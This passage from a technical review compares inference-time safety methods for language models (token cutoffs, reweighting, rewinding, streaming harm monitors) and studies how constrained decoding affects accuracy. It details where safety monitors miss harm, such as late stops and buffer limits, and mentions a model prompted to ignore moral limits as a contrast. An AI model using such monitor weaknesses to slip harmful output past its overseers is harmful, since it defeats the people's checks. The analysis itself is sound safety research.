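Einbinder and colleagues compared the cutoff with three other methods, using the same value estimator for all of them. One was Controlled Decoding, the reweighting method of Mudgal and colleagues. The version in this comparison draws 40 tokens, reweights them by value and samples one.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes another method, designed to work with an ordinary reward model. At each step the software takes the k most probable tokens, adds w times the reward to the language model's score for each, and usually picks the token with the highest total. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and at high w the answers became less relevant to the prompt. Khanov and colleagues report similar gains in reward on the pretrained version of the model.

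The effect of w depends on which score the software adds the reward to. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes adding it to the logits, while Einbinder and colleagues add it to the token's probability. In the three-token example with w = 1.5, adding to the logits selects B and adding to the probabilities selects C. Einbinder and colleagues' results for ARGS may therefore not apply to the logit version.

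The last method was CARDS, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. It writes a short segment, stops when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, and scores the text so far. It always accepts a segment that scores at or above a threshold τ. Below the threshold, it accepts the segment with probability

e^{(score − τ)/β}

and otherwise draws a new one. As β approaches zero, this becomes a hard cutoff.

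Li and colleagues found that reward models stay accurate on segments that end at these natural breaks. *TreeBoN* (2024) found little correlation between the scores of partial and complete answers when the answers were longer than 128 tokens. Einbinder and colleagues avoid this problem by using their trained value estimator, and they apply CARDS to single tokens instead of segments. With their β of 0.1, a token that scores 0.1 below the threshold has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.3 below has a 5% chance, so this version of CARDS is close to a cutoff but still accepts some tokens just below the threshold.

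### Results at different settings

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, with prompts from three safety datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method ran at five settings, with 500 prompts per setting in the main comparison. Additional tests give the following figures for the cutoff with K = 40, all in percent:

| Target rate α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful |
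|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 85 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| 25 | 64 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 69 | 85.5 | 55.5 |
| 45 | 44 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 48 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| 65 | 31 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31 | 92.5 | 51.0 |
| 85 | 13 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 15 | 95.0 | 47.0 |

Without the filter, 84% of answers on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails were harmless. The 5% target therefore brought no measurable gain in safety on either dataset, and neither did the 25% target on BeaverTails. Larger gains came only at settings where the filter changed more than half of all answers.

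At α = 45% on HH-RLHF, the share of harmful answers fell from 16% to 6.5%. If the filter changed 45% of the safe answers, then out of every 100 answers it altered about 38 safe ones to remove 9 or 10 harmful ones. A hard stop with the same threshold would have cut off all 38. With the token cutoff, the user still gets a complete answer, and the share judged helpful was only five points lower than at α = 5%. Judging by the standard errors, each safety and helpfulness figure is based on about 200 prompts, so a five-point difference could be chance.

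The helpfulness score also falls when the filter works as intended, because the judge counts an answer as helpful if it does what the user asked, even if the request was for help with a crime. In one example, a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The unmodified model offered advice on planning a heist, supposedly for storytelling, while the filtered model gave tips on collecting jewellery. The judge is instructed to rate a safe substitute like this as unhelpful.

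In the main comparison, the cutoff had the highest similarity scores on all three datasets. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than that of the other methods on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. On safe answers, the other methods became less similar and less helpful at stronger settings, while the cutoff's results changed little. All the methods performed about equally well on unsafe answers. This supports the claim that the cutoff's benefit comes from leaving safe answers alone.

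At α = 85%, one of the strongest settings, 68% of answers on HH-RLHF had at least one step where all 40 candidate tokens fell below the threshold, so the software had to use a token below it. Generation slowed from 69 tokens per second at α = 5% to 45 at α = 85%.

### Why the similarity scores flatter the cutoff

Random sampling probably explains part of the cutoff's higher similarity. Even an unmodified model rarely repeats an answer unless both runs use the same random draws. The cutoff can keep the unmodified run's token whenever that token passes. Controlled Decoding draws 40 tokens and then samples again, which would change the answer even at λ = 0. ARGS always picks the highest-scoring token, so with w near zero it picks the model's most probable token at each step.

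Einbinder and colleagues report that all three of these methods changed every answer, which is surprising for CARDS at its mildest setting. For a prompt with a value of 0.9, its threshold would start at about 0.3 and fall towards 0.05, so it should reject few tokens. The changes are more likely to come from different random draws than from steering. Measuring KL divergence, or comparing each method with a second sample from the unmodified model, would separate the two effects.

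### Errors in the value estimates

The other possible advantage of a cutoff is that small errors matter only near the threshold. In the three-token example with c = 0.5, no token's value is within 0.15 of the threshold, so errors of up to 0.15 change nothing. Under reweighting at λ = 5, errors of that size can shift about a third of the probability between tokens. However, larger errors can shift more probability under a cutoff than under reweighting. An error of 0.25 could push B below the threshold, which would move all of its 75% to C. Under reweighting, an error of that size would shift less than half of the probability.

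Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the estimates at every step. At the highest level, the noise varied twice as much as the estimates themselves did over an answer. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers:

| Dataset | Unmodified | Cutoff, no added noise | Cutoff, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no added noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
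| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The cutoff was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels, but it was already safer on all three datasets without added noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the cutoff lost six points when noise was added, while Controlled Decoding lost none. The results show that the cutoff was safer at the chosen settings, but not that it was less sensitive to errors.

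Those settings favoured the cutoff. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, where a token certain to lead to a safe answer gains at most 22% in weight over one certain to lead to an unsafe answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the cutoff ran at α = 85%, which the paper's appendix advises against because it does little to preserve the model's behaviour.

Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to give both methods a similar c. But the cutoff requires every token to have a value of at least c, while reweighting requires only the average to reach it. In the three-token example, matching the methods at c = 0.5 would compare a cutoff that moves the distribution by 0.92 nats with reweighting at λ = 1, which moves it by 0.04 nats. A fairer test would match the two methods on safety or KL divergence before adding noise.

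Independent noise is also a milder error than consistent mistakes. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, argues that value estimators are inaccurate when trained only on the unmodified model's answers, because steering produces text outside the range of those answers. Einbinder and colleagues trained their estimator on such answers. In one of their examples, the unmodified model responded to a question about petrol bombs by discussing the term's history, while the filtered model began to describe the weapon.

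### Judges and capability

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the answers used to train the value estimator and judged the safety and helpfulness of the results. As in Korbak and colleagues' tagging experiment, the model's consistent mistakes therefore don't show up in the safety score. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its safety labels and agreed with 91% of them, which suggests that it labels typical answers reliably but doesn't rule out consistent mistakes on a few subjects.

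Davidov also released a value estimator for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, reports a test on 2,178 new prompts, with a separate model scoring helpfulness. The filter blocked tokens with a predicted risk of harm above 30%. This reduced the share of unsafe answers from 46.2% to 35.9%, and the average helpfulness score fell from 0.532 to 0.466. The calibrated threshold, which limits needless interventions, is about 80%. According to the card, the filter "barely intervenes" at this setting and the unsafe rate stays about the same, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to give up most of the safety benefit.

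None of these tests measures accuracy at a task, and similarity is a poor substitute for it. A maths answer with one wrong digit can be almost identical to the original, and a correct solution by another route can look quite different. Einbinder and colleagues report no results on maths, programming or general knowledge, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of those abilities a cutoff preserves compared with reweighting.

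## Experiments with rewinding instead of stopping

A hard stop loses the rest of an answer whenever the scorer raises a flag. An operator can instead use the same scorer to trigger a rewind, in which the software deletes the last few tokens and the model continues differently from there. After a false flag, the user usually still gets a complete answer, with a short delay.

### How far to go back

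Rewinding gives the same result as masking if the software deletes only the forbidden token and redraws until an allowed one comes up, and the same result as discarding if it goes back to the beginning each time.

In the crime novel, the suspect opens the drawer in 20% of chapters and then takes out a knife 95% of the time. If the scorer flags the knife and the software rewinds to the open drawer, each new attempt has only a 5% chance of avoiding a knife, so five attempts in a row fail 77% of the time. If the software keeps trying until it succeeds, cleavers appear in 20% of chapters, as they did under masking.

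If the software instead returns to the moment before the suspect opens the drawer, each attempt has an 81% chance of success. Five attempts in a row fail only about once in 4,000 times, and cleavers appear in 1.2% of chapters, the same rate as with discarding. Going back further takes more tokens per attempt but fewer attempts.

### Rewinding at every step

*RAIN* (2023), short for "Rewindable Auto-regressive INference", describes a method that rewinds constantly, without waiting for a flag. The model proposes several short continuations, and the software follows one of them. It then prompts the same model to judge whether the text so far is harmful. A verdict of "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The software asks twice, with the order of the two options swapped, and averages the scores. It then goes back and explores again, each time choosing the continuation with the highest

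average score + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the model's probability for the continuation, n is the number of times the software has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all candidates, and c sets how much the software explores. The average score is an estimate of the continuation's value. For example, the score of "Robbing is" is the average of the scores of "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". After enough rounds, the software keeps the continuation it tried most often and moves on.

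Most of the safety tests used LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models that had only been pretrained, and GPT-4 judged the answers. In the table, "best of 500" means the model wrote 500 answers and chose one itself.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's own judgements | Harmless: one draft | Harmless: best of 500 | Harmless: RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
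| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on the three largest models, while generating 500 drafts takes 500 times as long. This comparison probably exaggerates RAIN's advantage. The score has only three possible values (−1, 0 and 1), so if the model used it to choose among the 500 drafts, many would have tied for the top score. Far fewer drafts might have done as well.

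RAIN helped even when the model's judgements were barely better than chance, probably because it averages many of them and some errors cancel out. Only 61% of LLaMA 2 13B's judgements were correct, but ten human raters found that RAIN raised the model's share of harmless answers from 89.5% to 96.6%.

There is less evidence about capability. RAIN made small models slightly less helpful, and the difference was smaller for larger models. On TruthfulQA, a chat-tuned LLaMA 2 13B gave answers that were both truthful and informative 72.8% of the time with RAIN and 68.5% without it. *RAIN* reports no tests of maths or programming.

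### Reweighting every token in CARE's pilot study

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, first measured the downside of intervening on every token. They used *contrastive decoding*, which subtracts a second model's logits from those of the first. The first model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second was an "uncensored" version of it, prompted to ignore moral and legal limits. The strength, α, multiplies the logits before the subtraction.

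On prompts from BeaverTails, raising α from 0 to 1 reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6%. Among prompts where the original answer had been harmless, the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the answers to its own fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

The formula explains much of this collapse. In terms of probabilities, it is

new probability ∝ p(token) / p_uncensored(token)^α

At α = 1, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If both models give "the" a probability of 50% and a nonsense token a probability of one in a million, the two tokens get the same weight. DExperts avoids this by keeping the unmodified model's probability in its formula.

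The pilot study is therefore weak evidence against continuous reweighting in general. Hu and colleagues also ran ARGS on every token, restricting it to the model's ten most probable candidates. At its strongest setting, ARGS kept a quality score of 53.1%, but 11.6% of its answers were still harmful.

### Rewinding only after a flag

CARE restricts the intervention to passages that a classifier flags. The software hides the most recent 40 tokens from the user in a buffer. After every 20 new tokens, the classifier checks the whole answer so far. If it raises a flag, the software deletes the buffer, returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier and generates a replacement. It repeats this up to five times, and if every attempt fails, generation continues.

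The replacement can come from plain resampling, contrastive decoding, ARGS or a new method called *introspection*. In introspection, the software shows the model its answer and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software then adds the self-criticism to the buffer, and the model continues from there.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality score | Average wait, in tokens |
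|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token, α = 1 | 6.6% | 0.0% | not reported |
| ARGS on every token, strongest setting | 11.6% | 53.1% | not reported |
| Rewind, then redraw unchanged | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 |
| Rewind, then contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.6% | 49.6% | 58 |
| Rewind, then ARGS, strongest setting | 6.6% | 56.2% | 61 |
| Rewind, then introspection | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 |

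Redrawing without changes reduced harmful answers only from 12.3% to 10.1%, because the text before the buffer stayed the same and the model often went in the same direction again. Introspection worked better because it changed the direction of the text. The opening phrase alone left 6.1% of answers harmful, and the instruction to reflect alone left 5.8%.

Contrastive decoding at α = 1 ruined nearly every answer when it ran on every token, but the quality score stayed near 50% when it ran only after the classifier flagged an answer. Most of this difference comes from the unflagged answers, which it didn't change. The average could still include a small group of badly damaged answers, and Hu and colleagues don't report quality separately for harmless answers that the classifier flagged by mistake.

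Another version, which uses less compute, rewinds once and then intervenes for the rest of the answer without further checks. At α = 1, it reduced harmful answers to 3.5% and quality to 45.4%. At α = 0.25 and 0.5, it was slightly less safe than the full method and had about the same quality.

The safety figures are biased towards CARE because the same classifier triggers the rewinds and scores the final answers, so harmful answers that the classifier misses count as successes.

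Introspection leaves the model's apologies in the answer, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to users. In one of their examples, a user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. The answer breaks off with an apology three times before it reaches acceptable advice.

The wait also varies widely between answers. Every user waits for the first 40 tokens, which takes 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens per second. With introspection, rewinding adds an average of 17 tokens per answer. If this extra delay came only from the 12% of answers that were originally harmful, it averaged about 140 tokens for each of those.

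Lengthening the buffer improved safety much more than allowing extra attempts. With more attempts, the share of harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5%, while longer buffers cut it to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. The longest buffer was 60 tokens, so this wait implies an average of one rewind per answer. Only about one answer in eight was harmful to begin with, so many of these rewinds may have been unnecessary, although some answers may have needed several. Quality declined gradually as the wait grew.

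### Training a model to rewind itself

A developer can instead train the model to mark its own mistakes. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to produce special tokens that identify a passage to replace. There can be separate tokens for racism, sexism and other policy violations, and an operator can adjust the strength of rewinding for each one by changing its token's logit bias. A higher bias makes the model more likely to go back.

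*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a token that indicates how many tokens to delete. The software removes them from a small output buffer before the user sees them. Unlike in CARE, the model's internal state still includes the deleted text. Keeping that text saves computing time, but it can still influence what the model writes.

### How well monitors judge unfinished answers

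Stopping and rewinding both need a scorer that can judge text before it is complete. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) took ordinary detectors, trained on finished answers, and tested them on partial text. They also built the *Streaming Content Monitor*, which is trained on labels for individual words as well as whole answers. The table shows the share of harmless answers that each type of detector flagged.

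| Underlying model | Ordinary detector, finished answers | Ordinary detector, partial answers | Streaming monitor, partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 3.1% | 9.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The streaming monitors caught 95% to 98% of harmful answers. Training on partial text therefore removed most of the extra false flags without making the monitors miss many more harmful answers.

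The ordinary 7-billion-parameter detector may have been relying on the prompt more than the answer. A detector that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have caught 99% of the harmful answers in this dataset and wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones. The ordinary detector caught 98% and wrongly flagged 37%.

The streaming monitor stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens. About half of its stops came within the first 10% of the answer, and over 80% within the first 30%. Li and colleagues report these positions only for harmful answers, so we don't know how much of a harmless answer a user typically receives before a false stop.

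The monitor also has a strength setting, k, which is the number of tokens it must classify as harmful before it stops the answer. As k increased from 1 towards 10, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

These figures come from a test set in which 44% of answers were harmful. If only one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates as the 7-billion-parameter version would stop about 235 harmless answers for each harmful one.

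*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset where harm was rarer. Seven models answered about 6,000 prompts, and 3.7% of the answers were harmful. More than half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but at least 93% of the answers to those prompts were safe. Blocking the prompts labelled malicious would therefore have prevented mostly safe answers.

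Mishra and colleagues' best detector, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, caught 88% of harmful answers when it read them in full. One in four of its flags was wrong, which means it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless answers. To see how early the detectors could decide, Mishra and colleagues gave them only the first part of each answer. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the accuracy of the flags with the share of harmful answers caught. Llama Guard scored 0.05 from the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.89 from the full answer.

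The experiments did not include a live monitor. In live use, the software can't determine when an answer is 30% complete, because the answer's final length isn't known yet. A live monitor also checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false flag.

Frequent checks also require a fast detector. The one in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) checks the answer after each sentence. It was about 150 times faster than a detector that writes out its reasoning first, and slightly more accurate overall at identifying harmful answers. *SentGuard* (2026) also checks sentence by sentence, and runs most of its checks while the model is still writing. Stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test set.

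*FreoStream* (2026) attributes many false flags to the lack of future context, since the rest of an answer may show that a sensitive passage is harmless. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) addresses this by using sampled endings to train a monitor to forecast the harm in likely continuations. This is close to estimating the value of a partial text.

Common accuracy scores do not show whether a monitor stops at the right place. In the tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026), an answer counts as unsafe if the monitor raises a flag at any point, so stopping at the first word gets the same score as stopping at the last.

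*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming monitor with a middle category, "controversial", for text whose acceptability depends on the setting. Operators of the version that judges finished text can treat this category as either safe or unsafe. With the streaming monitor, an operator could rewind on "controversial" and stop only on "unsafe", so a borderline murder scene would delay the chapter instead of cutting it off.

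### What happens after a false flag

Suppose a harmless answer is 1,000 tokens long and the scorer raises independent false flags at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens.

| Response to a flag | Answers that finish | Average extra tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 37% | none |
| Start again from the beginning | 100% | about 700 |
| Go back 40 tokens and redraw | 100% | about 40 |

These random errors do very little harm with rewinding, which also leaves unflagged answers as the unmodified model wrote them. Continuous reweighting has no flags, so no answer ends early and there is no buffer to wait for. But every error in the scores shifts the probabilities a little, even in answers that needed no intervention. At low strength most users might never notice, but the errors can add up over a long text.

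As with discarding, redrawing does not help if the scorer flags every passage about surgery. CARE would use up its five attempts and then continue, so the user would still get a complete, harmless chapter about surgery after a delay, but the same rule also lets harmful answers through. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing after the last failed attempt, but then the user would lose any harmless answer that the scorer kept flagging, as with a hard stop.

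A false flag can also change what the answer says. In another of CARE's examples, a user asks how fraudsters stage car accidents to get money from drivers. After a flag, the answer changes to an apology followed by advice for drivers. That might suit a worried driver, but not a crime writer who needs to know how the fraud works.

### When rewinding fails

Rewinding works poorly when few of the model's likely continuations are acceptable. If a writer asks for a working poison recipe, most of what the model is likely to write is forbidden, however far back the software rewinds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, five attempts all fail 95% of the time. The software must then make the model more likely to write a different kind of continuation, such as a refusal or a vaguer scene.

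Rewinding also fails when the scorer detects harm too late. In the tests by Li and colleagues, harmful answers averaged about 416 words, so a stop after 18% comes at roughly 75 words. A 40-token buffer holds only about 30 words, so if the harm began in the first sentence, the user would already have seen it and the software could not take it back. CARE's classifier reads the visible text as well as the buffer, so it might then flag every replacement too.

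These problems are likely to be worse for a model that has only been pretrained. A model continuing a hateful web page assigns very little probability to a refusal, so redrawing would rarely produce one. Introspection prompts the model to change direction, but it requires a model that can follow an instruction to criticise itself, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on a tuned model. RAIN worked on pretrained models, but about 31% of LLaMA 7B's answers were still harmful.

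## Experiments on masking where answers can be marked right or wrong

Most of the safety experiments used a judge model to grade helpfulness. Developers also use masking to force output into a format, such as JSON or valid program code, so that other software can read it. Researchers can mark these outputs right or wrong, so they can directly measure how a hard constraint affects capability.

### Feasible mass

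Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the term *feasible mass* for the total probability that the model already gives to the allowed tokens at a step. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the feasible mass, so the KL divergence at that step is

−ln(feasible mass)

When the feasible mass is 0.5, every allowed token becomes twice as likely and the divergence is 0.69 nats. When it is 0.01, each becomes 100 times as likely and the divergence is 4.61 nats.

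A large divergence can leave the answer no worse. If the format requires an opening brace and the model gives the brace a probability of 1%, forcing it adds 4.61 nats to the divergence but doesn't determine the content of the answer. The answer may suffer later if the model reasons worse after a brace than after ordinary prose. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. With masking it returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

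### Accuracy with and without the mask

In their main maths tests, the JSON format had room for working, with a list of steps before the answer. Reddy and colleagues gave 500 problems to six instruction-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model size | Ordinary request | Request for JSON, no mask | Request for JSON, mask | Free draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
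| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask causes most of the loss. However, without the mask, a correct answer counted even if the model ignored the format. A model asked for JSON could still solve the problem in prose, whereas the mask forced it to work inside JSON. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of changing the probabilities from the effect of reasoning in an awkward format.

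### Drafting before constraining

The last column shows Reddy and colleagues' remedy. The model first writes a draft with no constraint, then writes the JSON version under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask changes less. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average feasible mass rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

Drafting recovered 33% to 76% of the accuracy lost relative to an ordinary request. Some of the remaining loss came from copying. In a test of four models, 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer, and the second stage almost never corrected a wrong draft.

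Some of the gain from drafting also came from generating more tokens. With the same total number of tokens, drafting still scored higher than plain masking, but its advantage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23 points to 3. That model had a limit of 600 tokens, which left only 300 for the draft. Drafting added 13% to the running time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the smallest model.

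Feasible mass only partly explains these gains. Reddy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness across drafts. They also say models with larger increases in feasible mass gained more accuracy, but their figures don't support this. The 1-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in feasible mass, from 0.46 to 0.82, and gained 6 points of accuracy, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.67 to 0.78 and gained 20 points.

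### Backtracking to the model's second choice

Masking can also produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher probability. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix and is using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gives a probability of 57% to "matrix_rank", a function that this version no longer has, 19% to its replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank", and only 0.2% to "matrix_power", which does a different calculation.

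The mask allows the model to start with "matrix" because "matrix_power" is a valid name. It then blocks "rank", which had a 99.6% probability at that point, so the model has to write something else. This raises the probability of "matrix_power" from 0.2% to 57.7%, but raises that of the correct function only from 19.2% to 20.1%. Discarding invalid names and redrawing would give the correct function a probability of at least 45%. The error is the same as with the cleaver in the crime novel, because the mask acts only after the model has written the words that lead up to the blocked one.

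*AdapTrack* sometimes goes back to an earlier token, depending on how much probability the mask has removed. After the mask blocks "rank", the software recalculates the probability that the model should have started with "matrix". This falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the software keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another first token. It applies the same test to every earlier token. The researchers prove that this preserves the model's relative probabilities for the texts the software has explored. The software treats unexplored continuations as valid until it finds otherwise.

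They tested the method on code models that had only been pretrained. In the first test, the model had to call an old function from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, under the longer name that the new version requires. The second test used the same functions in real code from GitHub. HumanEval and MBPP are general programming tests, for which a type checker supplied the mask. The table shows the percentage of correct first attempts:

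| Test | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B: no mask | Mask | Backtracking | StarCoder2 7B: no mask | Mask | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, constructed test | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 45.4 |
| Renamed functions, GitHub code | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 | 15.9 | 29.8 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 56.7 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

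The largest gains came on tasks that the researchers chose because the model's preferred name was invalid. On general programming, backtracking improved on masking by 0.6 to 5 points for these two models. Backtracking took about 60% more model calls than masking in the constructed test, and going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

On MBPP, StarCoder2 did better with no constraint than with either method. The researchers attribute this to the type checker. In these first attempts the model always took the most probable token, so a perfect mask would have left every correct program unchanged.

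### A cheaper correction

*The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026) proposes a correction that works without backtracking. For each grammar, the researchers draw 1,000 outputs without a mask and record which are valid. They train a small classifier to predict whether an output will be valid from the next token and from information the masking software already tracks about its position in the grammar. During generation, the software reweights the allowed tokens by the classifier's estimates, as FUDGE does.

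On 14 grammars for logical formulas, the simplest full version reduced the average KL divergence from the exact distribution to 0.04 nats, down from 0.16. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which uses the errors in each output to adjust the probabilities for later ones. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was closest to the exact distribution on one.

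The researchers did not measure whether the outputs were correct. They calculated the divergence only over valid texts that the unmodified model had produced in 1,000 draws, so they would have missed any text that masking made common but that was too rare to appear in those draws.

### When removing invalid outputs raises accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking the final answer does not harm accuracy when the prompt and the reasoning are held fixed. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by the feasible mass at each of its steps, and no feasible mass is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and takes two steps with feasible masses of 0.5 and 0.8, its probability rises to 0.75. The proof requires that the mask allows the correct answer and that the scorer counts an answer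 in any other format as wrong.

In one experiment, ten models had to join the last letters of four names. Each model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced only the JSON format added at most 1.2 points to the scores of nine of the ten models. Also requiring exactly four letters added another 1 to 17 points to each model's score. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the stricter mask led it to write "oyaa". Other corrections only removed spaces between letters, which ordinary software could have done afterwards.

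The gains were much larger when the model had to reason inside JSON, but many of them depended on strict scoring. On school maths, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one, because the scoring program could parse only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that such failures often occurred because models explained the solution in prose before giving the JSON or put formatting marks around it, although a person could still have read the answers.

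Constraints on the reasoning itself are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On school maths, this raised the accuracy of two small models by about 2 points and changed that of the other five by less than 1. On competition problems from 2026, three models gained 1 to 2.4 points and one lost 6.6, but the scores varied by several points from run to run.

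Such a constraint helps if it removes a larger share of the reasoning that leads to wrong answers than of the reasoning that leads to right ones, but an operator rarely knows these shares in advance. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a rule keeps half of its successful lines of reasoning and a quarter of its unsuccessful ones. With exact conditioning, accuracy rises to 75%. If the shares are reversed, it falls to 43%.

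### Whether the studies conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Reddy and colleagues' table compares masked answers with all the model's correct answers, whatever their format, while Nguyen and colleagues compare them only with correct answers that software could read. When Reddy and colleagues also counted badly formatted answers as wrong, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 500 maths problems with prompting alone and 47.6% with masking. Across all six models, the effect of masking ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 3.4.

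In one exception, the same 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on school maths with prompting but 86.4% with masking, even under the strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues' proof rules this out if the mask was the only difference, so the prompts, length limits or accepted formats probably differed too.

*AdapTrack* is also consistent with the proof. In the PyTorch example, masking slightly raised the probability of the correct function, as the proof requires, but it raised the probability of a wrong function far more. Masking can therefore do better than no constraint but much worse than exact conditioning.

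Both groups also found that models usually do better if they reason before the constraint begins. Qwen3-1.7B joined the letters correctly 65.2% of the time when it reasoned first and 9.8% when it reasoned inside JSON, with masking in both cases. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 92.8% and 88.9%.

### From formats to harmful text

Masking distorts probabilities in the same way whether the forbidden token breaks a format or names a weapon. The accuracy gains carry over less well to harm filtering, because they depend on an exact rule. A JSON parser can check every token against a complete definition, but a harm scorer only estimates harm and may exclude the correct answer. If it forbids the only correct answer to a medical question, accuracy on that question falls to zero. The imperfect type checker caused a milder version of this problem when it lowered StarCoder2's accuracy on MBPP by almost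 5 points.

Another difference is that a harm scorer may block text that a novelist or a doctor needs, while removing invalid JSON loses nothing because software can't use it.

Even an exact ban can reduce accuracy if it removes the words the model would otherwise use. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the models could still express either judgement. The prompt still called for the forbidden words, so the models could not follow their instructions. A content filter could create a similar conflict if the prompt doesn't mention it.

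The remedies also need changes when the content itself is forbidden. Drafting first works for formats because the draft contains the right content in the wrong form. A draft of forbidden content supplies the harmful material, and the model may still paraphrase it if the mask covers only particular words. Backtracking and the low-compute correction both rely on software that identifies valid outputs. For harmful text, an operator would have to use a trained scorer instead, and its errors would affect how often the software backtracks and which tokens it makes more likely.

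## What filters and stops have done in deployed products

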